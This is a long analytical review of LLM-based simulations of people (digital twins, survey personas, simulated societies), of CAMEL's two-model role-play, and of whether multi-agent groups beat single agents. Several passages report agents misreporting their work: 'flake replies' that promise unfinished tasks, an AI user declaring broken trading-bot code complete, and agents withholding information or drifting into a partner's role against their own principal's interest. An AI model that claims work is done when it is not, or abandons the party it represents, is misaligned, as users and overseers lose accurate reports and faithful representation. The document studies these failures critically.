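In the original study, which used GPT-4o, the agents matched 68.85% of the participants' survey answers. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched 81.25% of their own answers. Park and colleagues divided the first figure by the second to get a normalised accuracy of 0.85. Agents given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology reached 0.71, and those given only a paragraph the person had written about themselves reached 0.70.

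Suppose a participant answers 100 questions and gives the same answer to 80 of them two weeks later. An agent that matches 68 of the original answers scores 68/80, or 0.85, even though it got 32 answers wrong. If a less consistent participant repeated only 60 answers, an agent that matched 51 of the original answers would also score 0.85.

The normalisation is reasonable, because an agent can't be expected to predict answers that a person gives almost at random. But random guessing would match 27% of the survey answers, for a normalised score of about 0.33. Scores can also exceed 1. If someone answers yes to a question 70% of the time, independently on each occasion, they will agree with themselves 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). An agent that always says yes will be right 70% of the time and score 1.21.

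### The rerun with a newer model

In 2026, Park and colleagues revised the paper, reran the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, and removed 27 survey questions that closely resembled questions in the interview. Agents given the interview now got 69.4% right, barely more than agents running on GPT-4o had on the full set. The interviews stated the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave the model a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten.

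The revision also changed one of the original conclusions. In 2024, agents built from interviews scored 0.85 on the General Social Survey, while agents built from the participants' other survey and game answers scored 0.76. In the rerun, interviews and survey answers worked equally well, and combining them added about three points. In a comparison of 200 participants, agents built from both matched the person's answers 73% of the time, agents with only demographic information 61%, and the participants matched their own answers 80% of the time. Detailed information about a person therefore closed a little under two-thirds of the gap between the demographic agents and the participants' own consistency.

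The agents were much worse at predicting people's choices in the games. On a scale from 0 to 1, their predictions were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, depending on what information they had. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and the participants' own choices differed by 0.21 between the two sessions. Two hours of someone's life story didn't help the model predict how that person would divide money. The agents also came closer than people did to the choices that would earn the most.

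Three of the researchers later co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth holds equity in it. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company, but made the revisions afterwards.

### Digital twins and individual differences

A digital twin is an agent built from one person's data. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran the largest test of digital twins, with 19 preregistered studies and 164 outcomes. They prompted each twin with all the answers one person had already given to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. They then ran new studies with the same people, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and political donations, and compared their answers with the twins'.

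Peng and colleagues define accuracy as 1 minus the ratio of the average error to the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Almost any method scores high on this measure, so they also calculated the correlation between people and twins on each question.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Average correlation |
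|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The 500 answers made no significant difference to accuracy compared with demographics alone. They did raise the correlation, which measures whether the twins rank people in the right order, but only to 0.20, which is still weak. The two measures can differ because a model that gives everyone a near-average answer makes small errors but doesn't distinguish between people. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and other settings raised the correlation to 0.23 at best.

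These results can be consistent with the score of 85% because the two studies measured different things. The original analysis of the 1,000-person study calculated correlations across questions for each participant, while Peng and colleagues calculated them across participants for each question. Suppose nearly everyone strongly agrees that children should learn to read and strongly disagrees that theft should be legal. An agent that gives those answers for everybody will correlate well with each person but can't distinguish any two of them. Correlation across participants is more useful for predicting who will vote for a candidate or buy a product.

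The new questions in the twin study were also further from what the participants had already told the researchers. Peng and colleagues objected that the 2024 study's data weren't public and that outsiders couldn't tell how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. The revised study partly addresses this by removing near-duplicates and offering academics access to the survey responses, though not to the interviews. It also found that its combined agents resembled the real person more than a generic agent, while Peng and colleagues had found the opposite for their twins. The most likely explanation is that personal data helps when the new question is close to something the person has already discussed. Park and colleagues similarly say that an interview about fashion wouldn't be worth collecting for a task about exercise.

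Jia and Sharma (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, reached a compatible result with the LISS panel, a Dutch survey that questions the same people repeatedly. They built agents from answers given before 2023 and tested them on later ones. The agents did best on questions where people's answers vary little, and worst on subjective questions and unusual respondents. Performance depended more on these patterns in the human answers than on the choice of model. Retrieving relevant past answers gave the clearest gains, so selective memory may be useful even when the context window is large.

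### Group averages and lost variation

A pollster may not care who gives which answer as long as the totals are right. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a test of simulated respondents on the European Social Survey. The simulations recovered almost nothing about individuals in any condition, and their success with individuals was unrelated to their success with the aggregate results.

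On a typical outcome, the average response from Peng and colleagues' digital twins differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations. The researchers calculated that a survey of ten people would have roughly the same error. Using ten thousand twins would not reduce it, because the error comes from bias in the model rather than sampling.

Comparisons with real opinion polls have produced similar results. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, written for the Pew Research Center, Smith (2026) reported that digital twins estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. The companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that simulated respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal.

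Morris, Leff and Enns found in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that one system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Verasight, which published the study, is a polling company with a commercial interest in human respondents. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the model had already absorbed the results of frequent polls, and it means the system was accurate on the kind of question where pollsters needed it least.

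Answers within simulated groups also vary too little. In 154 of Peng and colleagues' 164 outcomes, the twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than the people's. The revised 1,000-person study found the same problem and measured how much personal data could reduce it.

| Measure | Demographics only | Interview and survey | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to participants | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
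| Average correlation between two answers | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to participants | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

The second and third rows show that simulated people are too predictable. A simulated person who is conservative on one issue is conservative on the next, while real people hold more mixed views. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that several other studies found the same problem. It also cites a study in which a Gaussian copula, a purely statistical method of generating correlated answers, did as well as the best language models.

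### Simulated societies

The claim that news and invitations spread through Smallville without a script is about emergent group behaviour, not individuals or averages. Social scientists have studied such processes since the 1970s with agent-based models, in which many simple simulated individuals follow rules and interact. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed newer versions that use LLMs as the individuals. It found that many of these studies relied only on subjective judgments of believability, and that even the most rigorous ones didn't adequately show that the simulation's output was accurate enough for its intended purpose.

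Larooij and Törnberg classify validation as subjective or objective, and as internal to the model or external, meaning that it uses outside evidence. The Smallville interviews were subjective and external, because human judges ranked the answers. Rerunning the town with slightly different settings would have been objective and internal. Comparing how news spread in Smallville with records of how it spreads in a real town would have been objective and external. Only this last kind of test could show that the simulation is accurate.

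They argue that LLMs may make the old problems worse. Simple rules let a researcher see why a pattern arose, while an LLM's output depends on billions of parameters and can differ from run to run. A model may also seem to generate a historical event from its agents' interactions when it is reproducing the event from its training data. Even a perfect match with the real pattern wouldn't prove the mechanism right, because different mechanisms can produce the same result.

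Lost variation can do more damage here than in a survey. In an example by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, 100 people are deciding whether to join a riot. One will start it alone, another will join after one person has, another after two, and so on up to 99, so everyone ends up rioting. If a simulation replaces them with 100 people who each need about 50 others to go first, the average number needed is almost unchanged, but nobody riots. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), critical reviews still find that LLM agents drift toward a generic average.

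Better validation is possible. The same paper describes a 2023 social network simulator whose developers checked it against real social media data, testing its predictions of what each individual would do next and comparing its overall patterns with the real ones.

### Uses that tolerate error

Defenders of simulation mostly accept these measurements but argue about which uses the results rule out. In Stanford HAI's article *social science moves in silico*, the researcher Jacy Reese Anthis argues that social science needs tools that keep pace with a changing society, and expects another year of work to bring substantial improvements. Park and colleagues recommend using simulations to explore a wider range of questions and study designs before collecting data from people. They say their results don't establish that simulated observations can or should replace human ones. They also say that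 anyone who needs accurate effect sizes, subgroup effects or population distributions must first validate the simulation for that purpose.

Across their five experiments, the sizes of the simulated effects correlated at 0.92 with the real ones, so a researcher could use agents to guess which of several messages will work best, although five experiments are few. But the combined agents exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 4.9. The number of participants an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who relied on an effect exaggerated that much would recruit only about 1/24 of the people needed. In the one experiment where people showed no significant effect, agents with demographic information produced a positive effect and agents with survey answers produced a negative one.

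Another approach is to combine simulated answers with human ones. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, study several estimators that do this. In the basic version, a researcher surveys a random sample and also has the model predict answers for that sample and for a much larger group:

estimate = Y + λ(F − f)

Here Y is the sample's average answer, f is the model's average prediction for the sample and F is its average prediction for the larger group. The weight λ sets how much the predictions count. If 55% of the sample support a policy, and the model predicted 62% for the sample and 60% for the larger group, then with λ = 1 the estimate is 55 + (60 − 62), or 53%, because subtracting one prediction from the other cancels the model's tendency to overstate support.

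This protects the result from a biased model, but how much precision it adds depends on how well the model predicts individuals. With the best choice of λ and a very large second group, the variance of the estimate falls by a fraction r², where r is the correlation between predictions and real answers. Peng and colleagues' average correlation of 0.20 would reduce the variance by 4%, about the same as adding four people to a survey of 100. With a correlation of 0.7, a researcher would need about half as many human respondents for the same precision.

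## CAMEL: two models in the roles of user and assistant

In CAMEL, two models talk to each other to complete a task, whereas Smallville's characters talk because they are neighbours. A person who uses a chatbot for a long task has to keep deciding what to ask for next, which is hard without some knowledge of the subject. Li and colleagues have a second model make those decisions.

CAMEL's main example starts with a person who wants a trading bot for the stock market. The person writes down the idea and chooses two roles, a stock trader as the user and a Python programmer as the assistant. A separate model call, the task specifier, then adds details that were not in the original idea. The bot should now monitor social media for positive or negative comments about a particular stock and trade on the results. The task specifier is prompted to be creative, which helps someone with only a vague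 plan, but the two agents may then solve a task that nobody wanted.

After this, the human takes no further part. The AI user first tells the AI assistant to install the necessary Python libraries, and the AI assistant replies with a list of them and the installation commands. The AI user then tells it to import the libraries. In later instructions, the AI user asks for functions that search for posts, rate their tone, look up the share price and place an order. After 14 instructions, the AI user declares the task complete.

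Li and colleagues write the conversation up to time *t* as a set of pairs, each made up of an instruction *I* and its solution *S*:

Mₜ = {(I₀, S₀), …, (Iₜ, Sₜ)}

With *U* for the AI user and *A* for the AI assistant, the next round is

Iₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ)

Sₜ₊₁ = A(Mₜ, Iₜ₊₁)

Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ ∪ {(Iₜ₊₁, Sₜ₊₁)}

The user model reads the whole conversation and writes one instruction. The assistant model reads the conversation, including the new instruction, and writes a solution. The program adds the instruction and solution to the conversation and repeats the process.

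In the experiments, *U* and *A* are both gpt-3.5-turbo. They differ only in the system message, a text that the program puts before the conversation. The "programmer" and the "trader" therefore have the same training, and both receive the same history. Any benefit from the arrangement has to come from splitting the work into steps or from the way a role changes what the model writes.

### The inception prompt

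Li and colleagues use what they call inception prompting: they write instructions only at the start, and the two models then prompt each other. The two system messages are nearly symmetrical. In each, "you" means the model that receives the message and "I" means its partner, so the assistant's rules read as if the user had written them.

| Line in the prompt | Given to | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Never forget your role or mine | Both | Tells each model who it is and who its partner is |
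| "Never flip roles!" | Both | Stops the assistant from taking over and the user from obeying it |
| The task, followed by "Never forget our task!" | Both | Keeps the conversation on the subject |
| One instruction at a time | Both | Keeps each request small enough for one solution |
| Decline an instruction honestly, with reasons, if it is impossible, immoral or illegal | Both | Prevents harmful, illegal, false or misleading answers |
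| Start with "Solution:" and give specific examples | Assistant | Prevents vague replies and empty promises |
| End with "Next request." | Assistant | Keeps the conversation moving |
| Give instructions in one of two fixed formats, with or without an input | User | Produces regular pairs that can serve as training data |
| Instruct me and don't ask me questions | User | Keeps the user in charge |
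| When the task is complete, send only a fixed end marker | User | Prevents endless thanks and goodbyes |
| Don't send the marker until my answers have solved the task | User | Prevents an early stop |

Li and colleagues don't explain every line of the prompts. The purposes given here for the task reminder, the single instruction, the ban on questions and the ban on stopping early are inferred from the wording.

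A small ablation shows that some of these aims conflict. Without the assistant's fixed opening and closing words, more conversations ended with the task marked complete, and fewer ended because the assistant had started giving instructions. But the assistant also made considerably more empty promises. Adding a plan of subtasks at the start had much the same effects.

### When a conversation stops

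The program ends a conversation when one of five things happens:

- The user gives no instruction for three rounds.
- The assistant gives the user an instruction.
- The user sends the end marker.
- Either model reaches its token limit.
- The conversation reaches 40 messages.

The last rule limits the cost, which grows with the square of the conversation's length. Few conversations reached that limit. The programming conversations most often stopped at the token limit, because code uses many tokens. The general ones most often ended under the second rule, because the assistant instructed the user even though the prompt forbids it.

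### 25,000 conversations and four kinds of failure

Li and colleagues used this procedure to produce a dataset of 25,000 conversations, which they named AI Society. They had the model list 50 roles for the assistant, 50 for the user, and 10 tasks for each combination of the two. They also produced a set of programming conversations, single questions and answers in mathematics and science, and a Misalignment dataset of harmful tasks, which is relevant to the safety risks of such systems. Because they combined every assistant role with every user role, some pairings are odd, such as an actor helping an accountant prepare financial reports.

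The main paper describes four failures but doesn't give a rate for any of them. The first is role flipping. In one example about reviewing translated documents, the user says it will share an online folder. The assistant replies with its own instruction, asking for the first document by a made-up name. The user then apologises that, as an AI language model, it can't see the documents, and the assistant keeps giving instructions.

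In the second failure, the assistant repeats the user's instruction. When the user asked for an exercise to help actors take direction, the assistant announced an exercise and then repeated the request word for word. In the third, which Li and colleagues call a flake reply, the assistant promises to do the task but doesn't do it. One assistant that should have written a test script replied only that it would write one.

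The fourth is a conversation that never ends, in which the two models keep thanking each other and saying goodbye. In the published example, the assistant remarks that they seem to be stuck in a loop and asks if it can help with anything else, and then the goodbyes resume. Neither model can leave the conversation, because each must produce a message whenever the program calls it.

Several of these failures occur because the tasks often assume that the models have a calendar, email or files, which they don't. An assistant asked for a bank statement can do little except refuse, invent the contents or promise to fetch it.

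### Counting the flips

Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024), in *Under the Surface*, searched the released AI Society conversations for role flips, using the labels that the prompt requires. They counted a flip when a message from the AI user contained "Solution:" or one from the AI assistant contained "Instruction:", unless the message contained both labels. By this measure, 2.94% of the conversations contained a flip.

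Every flip they found was by the AI user, even though instructions from the assistant were the main reason these conversations ended. CAMEL's program probably stopped the conversation when the assistant gave an instruction, and left that message out of the published data. If so, the 2.94% figure includes only flips that did not end the conversation immediately, and the full rate was much higher.

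In one example, the actor promises to retrieve the bank statements, then the credit card statements, and to enter all the expenses, none of which the model can do. The accountant apologises for an error in earlier messages and asks the actor to repeat the last instruction. The actor does so, and the accountant answers with a "solution", promising to enter the expenses itself. In another conversation, a social media manager copies a zoologist's list of guest speakers as its own solution, but goes back to giving instructions in its next message.

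Flips often followed messages with neither label, usually apologies or praise. Das and colleagues call these messages interruptions and found them in 26.12% of conversations. Of the conversations with an interruption, 8.22% also had a flip. The published percentages imply a rate of about 1.1% for the rest. When a conversation had both, the interruption came first 88.8% of the time. These figures are consistent with a confusing reply setting off the flip, but they don't prove it, because long conversations have more room for both.

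Length complicates the main finding too. Conversations with a flip averaged 20.1 messages, compared with 14.4 for the whole dataset, and Das and colleagues suggest that models find it harder to keep to a role as a conversation goes on. But longer conversations also offer more chances to flip. If every message carried the same small risk, the average length of the flipped conversations would be

μ + σ²/μ

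where μ is the average length of all conversations and σ is the standard deviation. With μ at 14.4, a standard deviation of about 9 messages would produce the figure of 20.1 without any increase in risk.

The risk of a flip does seem to grow as a conversation goes on, and the position of the flips is better evidence of this. Flips rarely occur in the first six messages. Unless many conversations are shorter than that, those messages make up about 40% of the dataset, so if the risk were constant, about 40% of the flips would occur there.

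The rate of role flipping also varies by occupation. Das and colleagues found up to a tenfold difference, for example between web developers and accountants, and differences in average conversation length didn't explain it. Each user occupation appears in 500 conversations, with about 15 flips on average. By chance alone, the counts for fifty occupations might range from about 6 to 25, a ratio of roughly four, so a tenfold difference is probably real. Nobody has explained why flips are so much more common in some occupations than in others.

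The same paper's figures for how often conversations wander off the subject come from a different dataset, Solo Performance Prompting, so they don't measure how often this happens in CAMEL.

### Role flipping in newer models

*Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) tested whether later models still take over their partner's role. It paired a customer agent with a seller agent to book a hotel room, buy a car or order supplies for a company. Unlike CAMEL's pairs, these agents had private information and partly conflicting goals. The customer agent's goal was good value and the seller agent's was revenue, so a customer agent that started talking like the hotel could end up with an expensive room. In one conversation, the customer agent proposed a package in the words a hotel would use, and the hotel agent accepted it.

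The researchers ran more than 2,500 conversations and had GPT-4o look for echoing, defined as an agent abandoning its identity and adopting its partner's. They counted echoing only in conversations that ended in a completed deal, which were 93.2% of all runs, so a measure of completed deals would have missed every failure they found.

The rate of echoing ranged from about 5% to 70%, depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64–73% of conversations, whatever the setting, while GPT-4o did so in 58% of car sales but only 17% of supply orders. GPT-5 had the lowest rates on average, at 2–10%, but size and quality don't explain the whole ranking, because the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B (11.5%) echoed less often than many larger models. Models that reason before they answer averaged 32.8%, compared with 37.7% for those that don't, and more reasoning effort made no difference.

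These percentages can't be compared with the 2.94% for CAMEL, because Das and colleagues searched for misplaced labels, while GPT-4o judged the content of whole conversations. The newer models therefore aren't necessarily worse. GPT-4o's verdicts agreed with human reviewers' 91.1% of the time on 150 conversations, so small differences between the best models mean little. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and their successors may behave differently.

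The timing resembles what Das and colleagues found. Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, in conversations that lasted 9.6 turns. If the risk had been the same at every turn, the average would have been about 5. In its review of earlier work, *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) offers one explanation, that the opening instructions may lose influence as the rest of the conversation grows. One of the experiments it covers found significant drift within eight rounds.

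*SPASM* (2026) proposes two other causes. Chat models receive a transcript with a role label on every message, and if both agents receive the same labels, one may mistake its partner's messages for its own. A small error can then grow, because each agent responds to what the other has just written. *SPASM* proposes showing each agent the conversation from its own side, with its own messages marked "self" and the other agent's marked "partner". CAMEL's system messages already use "you" and "I" in this way, but that evidently isn't enough to prevent the confusion.

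*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses the view that, without a human partner, a model's character drifts towards whatever its training reinforced most. This could explain why Shekkizhar and colleagues found more echoing in models playing customers than in those playing sellers, since chat models are trained far more in serving people than in acting as customers. However, they tested many more customer models than seller models, so the comparison is uneven.

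CAMEL's main defence against role flipping was to forbid it in the prompt. Shekkizhar and colleagues tried something similar by telling the customer agent that it represented only the customer and had no responsibility for the hotel's revenue. This helped only some models, and only a little. Reminding agents of their identity every few turns made the conversations disorderly. A reply format that required the agent to state its role every time worked best, reducing echoing to about 9%. However, they tested this format only on GPT and Claude Sonnet models, not the Gemini models, which included the worst one.

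The documentation for the CAMEL-AI software still advertises "zero-role-flip" collaboration and lists the original ban on flipping roles among its built-in rules. Shekkizhar and colleagues didn't test that software, but their results give good reason to doubt that a ban in the prompt can prevent every role flip.

### Training a small model on the data

Li and colleagues also meant the conversations to be training data. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a small open model from Meta, on their AI Society, programming, mathematics and science datasets, and called the result CAMEL-7B.

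| Model | HumanEval pass@1 | HumanEval pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 10.5% | 36.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 11.0% | 42.9% |
| CAMEL-7B | 14.0% | 57.9% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 69.4% | 94.0% |

The gain is about six problems out of 164 with a single attempt, and much larger with a hundred. Vicuna-7B, a chatbot that other researchers built on LLaMA, scored lower, which suggests that not every set of training chats would have worked as well.

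CAMEL-7B answers these questions alone, so its scores are evidence about the training data, not about two models working together. The scores also don't show that the conversations mattered, because the mathematics and science sets contain 110,000 problems that GPT-4 wrote and solved without role-play. A useful control would have been the same model trained on an equal amount of text from ordinary single answers by gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4.

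Li and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare CAMEL-7B with LLaMA-7B on 120 questions, and CAMEL-7B won all 120. LLaMA-7B was a weak baseline, because it had not been trained to answer questions. For example, when asked for the slope of a line, it repeated the question as the start of a sentence and stopped.

### The comparison with a single answer

Li and colleagues tested collaboration itself on 100 AI Society tasks and 100 programming tasks, comparing the pair's solution to each task with a single answer from gpt-3.5-turbo. People cast 453 votes on the AI Society tasks without knowing which answer was which. GPT-4 judged the answers for both sets of tasks.

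| Tasks | Judge | CAMEL better | Single answer better | Draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Society | People | 76.3% | 10.4% | 13.3% |
| AI Society | GPT-4 | 73.0% | 23.0% | 4.0% |
| Programming | GPT-4 | 76.0% | 24.0% | 0.0% |

The preference is far too strong to be chance. It is much less clear what people preferred, because they never saw the conversation, only a finished answer that GPT-4 had written from it. Li and colleagues had sensible reasons for this step, because GPT-4 could process more text and an answer in ordinary prose wouldn't reveal its origin. They instructed GPT-4 to extract the full solution from the conversation alone and to keep all the explanations and code. But a stronger model still determined the wording and order, and could have corrected mistakes, while the single answer from gpt-3.5-turbo went to the voters unedited. When GPT-4 acted as the judge, it was also comparing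 its own prose with another model's.

CAMEL also called the model more often than the baseline, which made one call. An average AI Society conversation has 14.4 messages, each of which takes a call. More calls produce more text, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that human judges may prefer longer answers. The voting guidelines listed comprehensiveness as a factor to consider.

In one published example, the task is to build a tool that analyses film footage and suggests the best cuts. The single model's answer is a six-step outline without any code. CAMEL's answer has scripts that split a video into frames, reassemble it and track faces. It looks far more useful, but none of the scripts suggests a cut, and the answer ends with an instruction to develop them further. A task written for two people also puts a model answering alone at a disadvantage. In another example, the task describes an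 artist and a doctor working together on medical illustrations, and the single model's answer mostly describes their collaboration again.

Nobody checked whether the solutions worked. In the trading bot example, the AI user declared the task complete although it couldn't run the code. The code gives the same name to two functions, one that decides on a trade and one that places it. Python keeps only the later definition, which needs seven inputs. The bot supplies only three when it tries to make a decision, so it will stop with an error the first time. Even if that were fixed, selling would fail because the function that decides to sell doesn't set a number of shares.

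A better experiment would add conditions that change one thing at a time.

| Added condition | What a comparison with CAMEL would test |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 rewrites the single gpt-3.5-turbo answer | How much of the advantage comes from the rewriting |
| One gpt-3.5-turbo model plans the task and works through it alone, using as many tokens as the pair, and GPT-4 rewrites the result | Whether two roles help beyond the extra computation |
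| gpt-3.5-turbo writes several separate answers with the same total number of tokens, and GPT-4 merges them | Whether a conversation is better than repeated attempts |
| GPT-4 answers the task directly | Whether the pair contributes anything that the rewriting model couldn't supply |

The second condition is the most important for the claim about cooperation. If one model with the same budget did as well as the pair, the AI user would be doing no more than prompting the other model to continue. For programming tasks, the experiment should also run each solution against tests, so that a preference for long answers can't affect the score. Li and colleagues did none of this, so their result shows only that people preferred a long answer edited by GPT-4 to a short one from gpt-3.5-turbo. Later comparisons of one model with several are needed to tell whether the second model contributed.

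## Whether several cooperating models do better than one

In a fair test of cooperation, a single agent and a group have the same model, tools and total number of tokens. The single agent must also be free to plan, retry and review its own work, because a group can do all of these. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) counts an agent that reviews its own work as a single agent, since one model still makes every decision in sequence. CAMEL's comparison with a single answer did not meet this standard.

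The token budget has to cover the whole group. If four agents split 100,000 tokens equally, each has 25,000, and every message between them uses up some of that. Kim and colleagues say that earlier evaluations often gave the competing systems different prompts, tools or budgets, so a reader can't tell what caused the difference in scores.

### What a group can gain and lose

Several agents can work at the same time, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of tokens. They can also keep separate contexts, so an agent reading company accounts doesn't have another agent's web searches in its context. Irrelevant text can lower accuracy, as it did for GPT-4o on LongMemEval. An agent that didn't write an answer can also check it without the reasoning that produced it in its context, which may make mistakes easier to notice.

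The drawback of separate contexts is that an agent learns what the others know only if they pass it on. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested this by dividing the facts about a decision, such as whom to hire, among four agents. The facts all four shared favoured the wrong option, and the facts that showed which option was right were each held by only one agent. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 did so in about 85% of 400 episodes, and groups of the other models in only 17–36%.

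Agents can also waste tokens by duplicating work, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three agents each get a question wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong in 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of cases. If they all make the same errors, the vote is wrong 20% of the time, no better than one agent, and uses three times as many tokens. Real agents can behave very similarly. When Anthropic started 30 agents on a shared programming project at the same moment, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name.

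Discussion between agents doesn't always correct errors. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two failures in forecasting. In one, agents criticised each other's forecasts and abandoned a minority view that was correct. In the other, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

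### Fourteen kinds of failure

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 traces (complete records of runs) from seven multi-agent systems, including ChatDev, in which models play the staff of a software company. Human experts read about 150 of the traces and listed 14 kinds of failure, revising the definitions until they could apply them consistently. A language model then used the list to label the full set.

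They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here *p* is the share of labels on which two labellers agree, and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 95% of labels and would agree on 60% by chance, kappa is 0.35/0.40, or about 0.88. Kappa was 0.88 among the human experts and 0.77 between the model and the experts. The 0.77 matters more for the results below because the model supplied most of the labels.

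| Class of failure | Share of all failures | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Actions that don't match the stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | Incorrect checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

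Many of these failures can also occur with a single agent. ReAct's agent, for example, repeated its steps too. Failures that only a group can have were rare. Ignoring another agent's input made up 1.9% of the total and withholding information 0.85%. Disobeying an assigned role, which includes the role flips seen in CAMEL, made up 1.5%. An agent may withhold information without leaving an obvious sign in the trace, so these low figures don't contradict Anthropic's experiment with divided facts. The study labelled no single-agent runs for comparison, so its results don't show how many of the failures came from using a group.

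Cemri and colleagues also tried to improve ChatDev without changing its model. Clearer role definitions raised its success rate on a small set of programming tasks by 9.4 points, and adding a check of the program against the original request raised it by 15.6 points. These gains are useful, but a single agent could also make the same check.

AgentVerse, a system in which a model first recruits a team of agents, did unusually badly with a small model, Qwen-2.5-14B. *MASLab* (2025) examined its failures on a set of mathematics problems and found that 57% happened because the model didn't write its output in the required format, so the system never produced an answer. Every extra handover between agents is another place where this can happen.

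*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a newer classification but covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer. The same faults may be common in successful runs too.

### One agent against four kinds of group

Kim and colleagues ran the controlled comparison that these classifications lack. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, with the same prompts and tools for every arrangement. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of group:

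- In an independent group, the agents never communicate, and the program joins their outputs together without comparing them.
- In a centralised group, one agent divides up the task, gives out the parts and combines the results.
- In a decentralised group, all the agents discuss the task with each other over several rounds.
- A hybrid group has a central agent and also lets the others exchange some messages.

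| Benchmark | One agent | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | about 55% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | about 21% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | about 56% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralised) |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
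| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

Averaged over all the benchmarks and groups, the relative change was −0.3%, so the choice of task mattered far more than whether a group was used. Small differences in the table mean little, because the software benchmark used only 20 tasks for each of eight models, and the gap between one agent and the best group is fewer than two solved tasks out of 160.

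The two extreme results have a plausible explanation. A question about a company's finances is easy to divide among agents. One can read regulatory news, another can read the company's filings, and a third can look at its operations. A central agent then combines their findings. A single agent tended to search these sources one after another and cover each in too little depth.

Crafting in Minecraft is a sequence of short steps. To make a diorite wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite to the crafting grid and made the wall. A centralised group had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, but a lookup takes one step and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did necessary work. Kim and colleagues had given the two benchmarks nearly the same complexity score, 0.41 for finance and 0.42 for crafting, so how well each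 task divides explains the difference in results better than how hard it is.

The budgets weren't perfectly equal. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of steps, giving a single agent more rounds to make up for the lack of parallel work, but they estimate that groups used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens for the same performance. The extra computation may therefore explain part of the gain in financial analysis, and it makes the losses more surprising. The independent groups were also weaker than they needed to be, because the program didn't combine their answers by vote or select the best one.

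### How much groups multiply errors

Kim and colleagues report that independent groups amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 7.8 for decentralised groups, 5.1 for hybrid ones and 4.4 for centralised ones. These factors are estimated from the tokens in each trace and describe the extra work that coordination failures cause, so 17.2 does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers.

A second measure divides the group's failure rate by the single agent's. Independent groups succeeded 37.0% of the time on average and single agents 46.6%, so the ratio is 63.0/53.4, or 1.18. The groups' ratios were generally between about 1.1 and 1.3. Groups in which some agent checks the others' work do better on both measures, but the measure with the larger values didn't significantly predict performance once the researchers controlled for other features of the groups.

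They also fitted a statistical model to find out when a group is worthwhile. Its main practical rule is that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of a benchmark's tasks. In the table, however, the decentralised groups gained slightly on office tasks from a baseline of 62.9%. The statistical model correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87% of cases that weren't used to fit it, but explained only 37% of the variation in scores. A simpler version that used only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%, so detailed measurements of how the agents communicated added very little.

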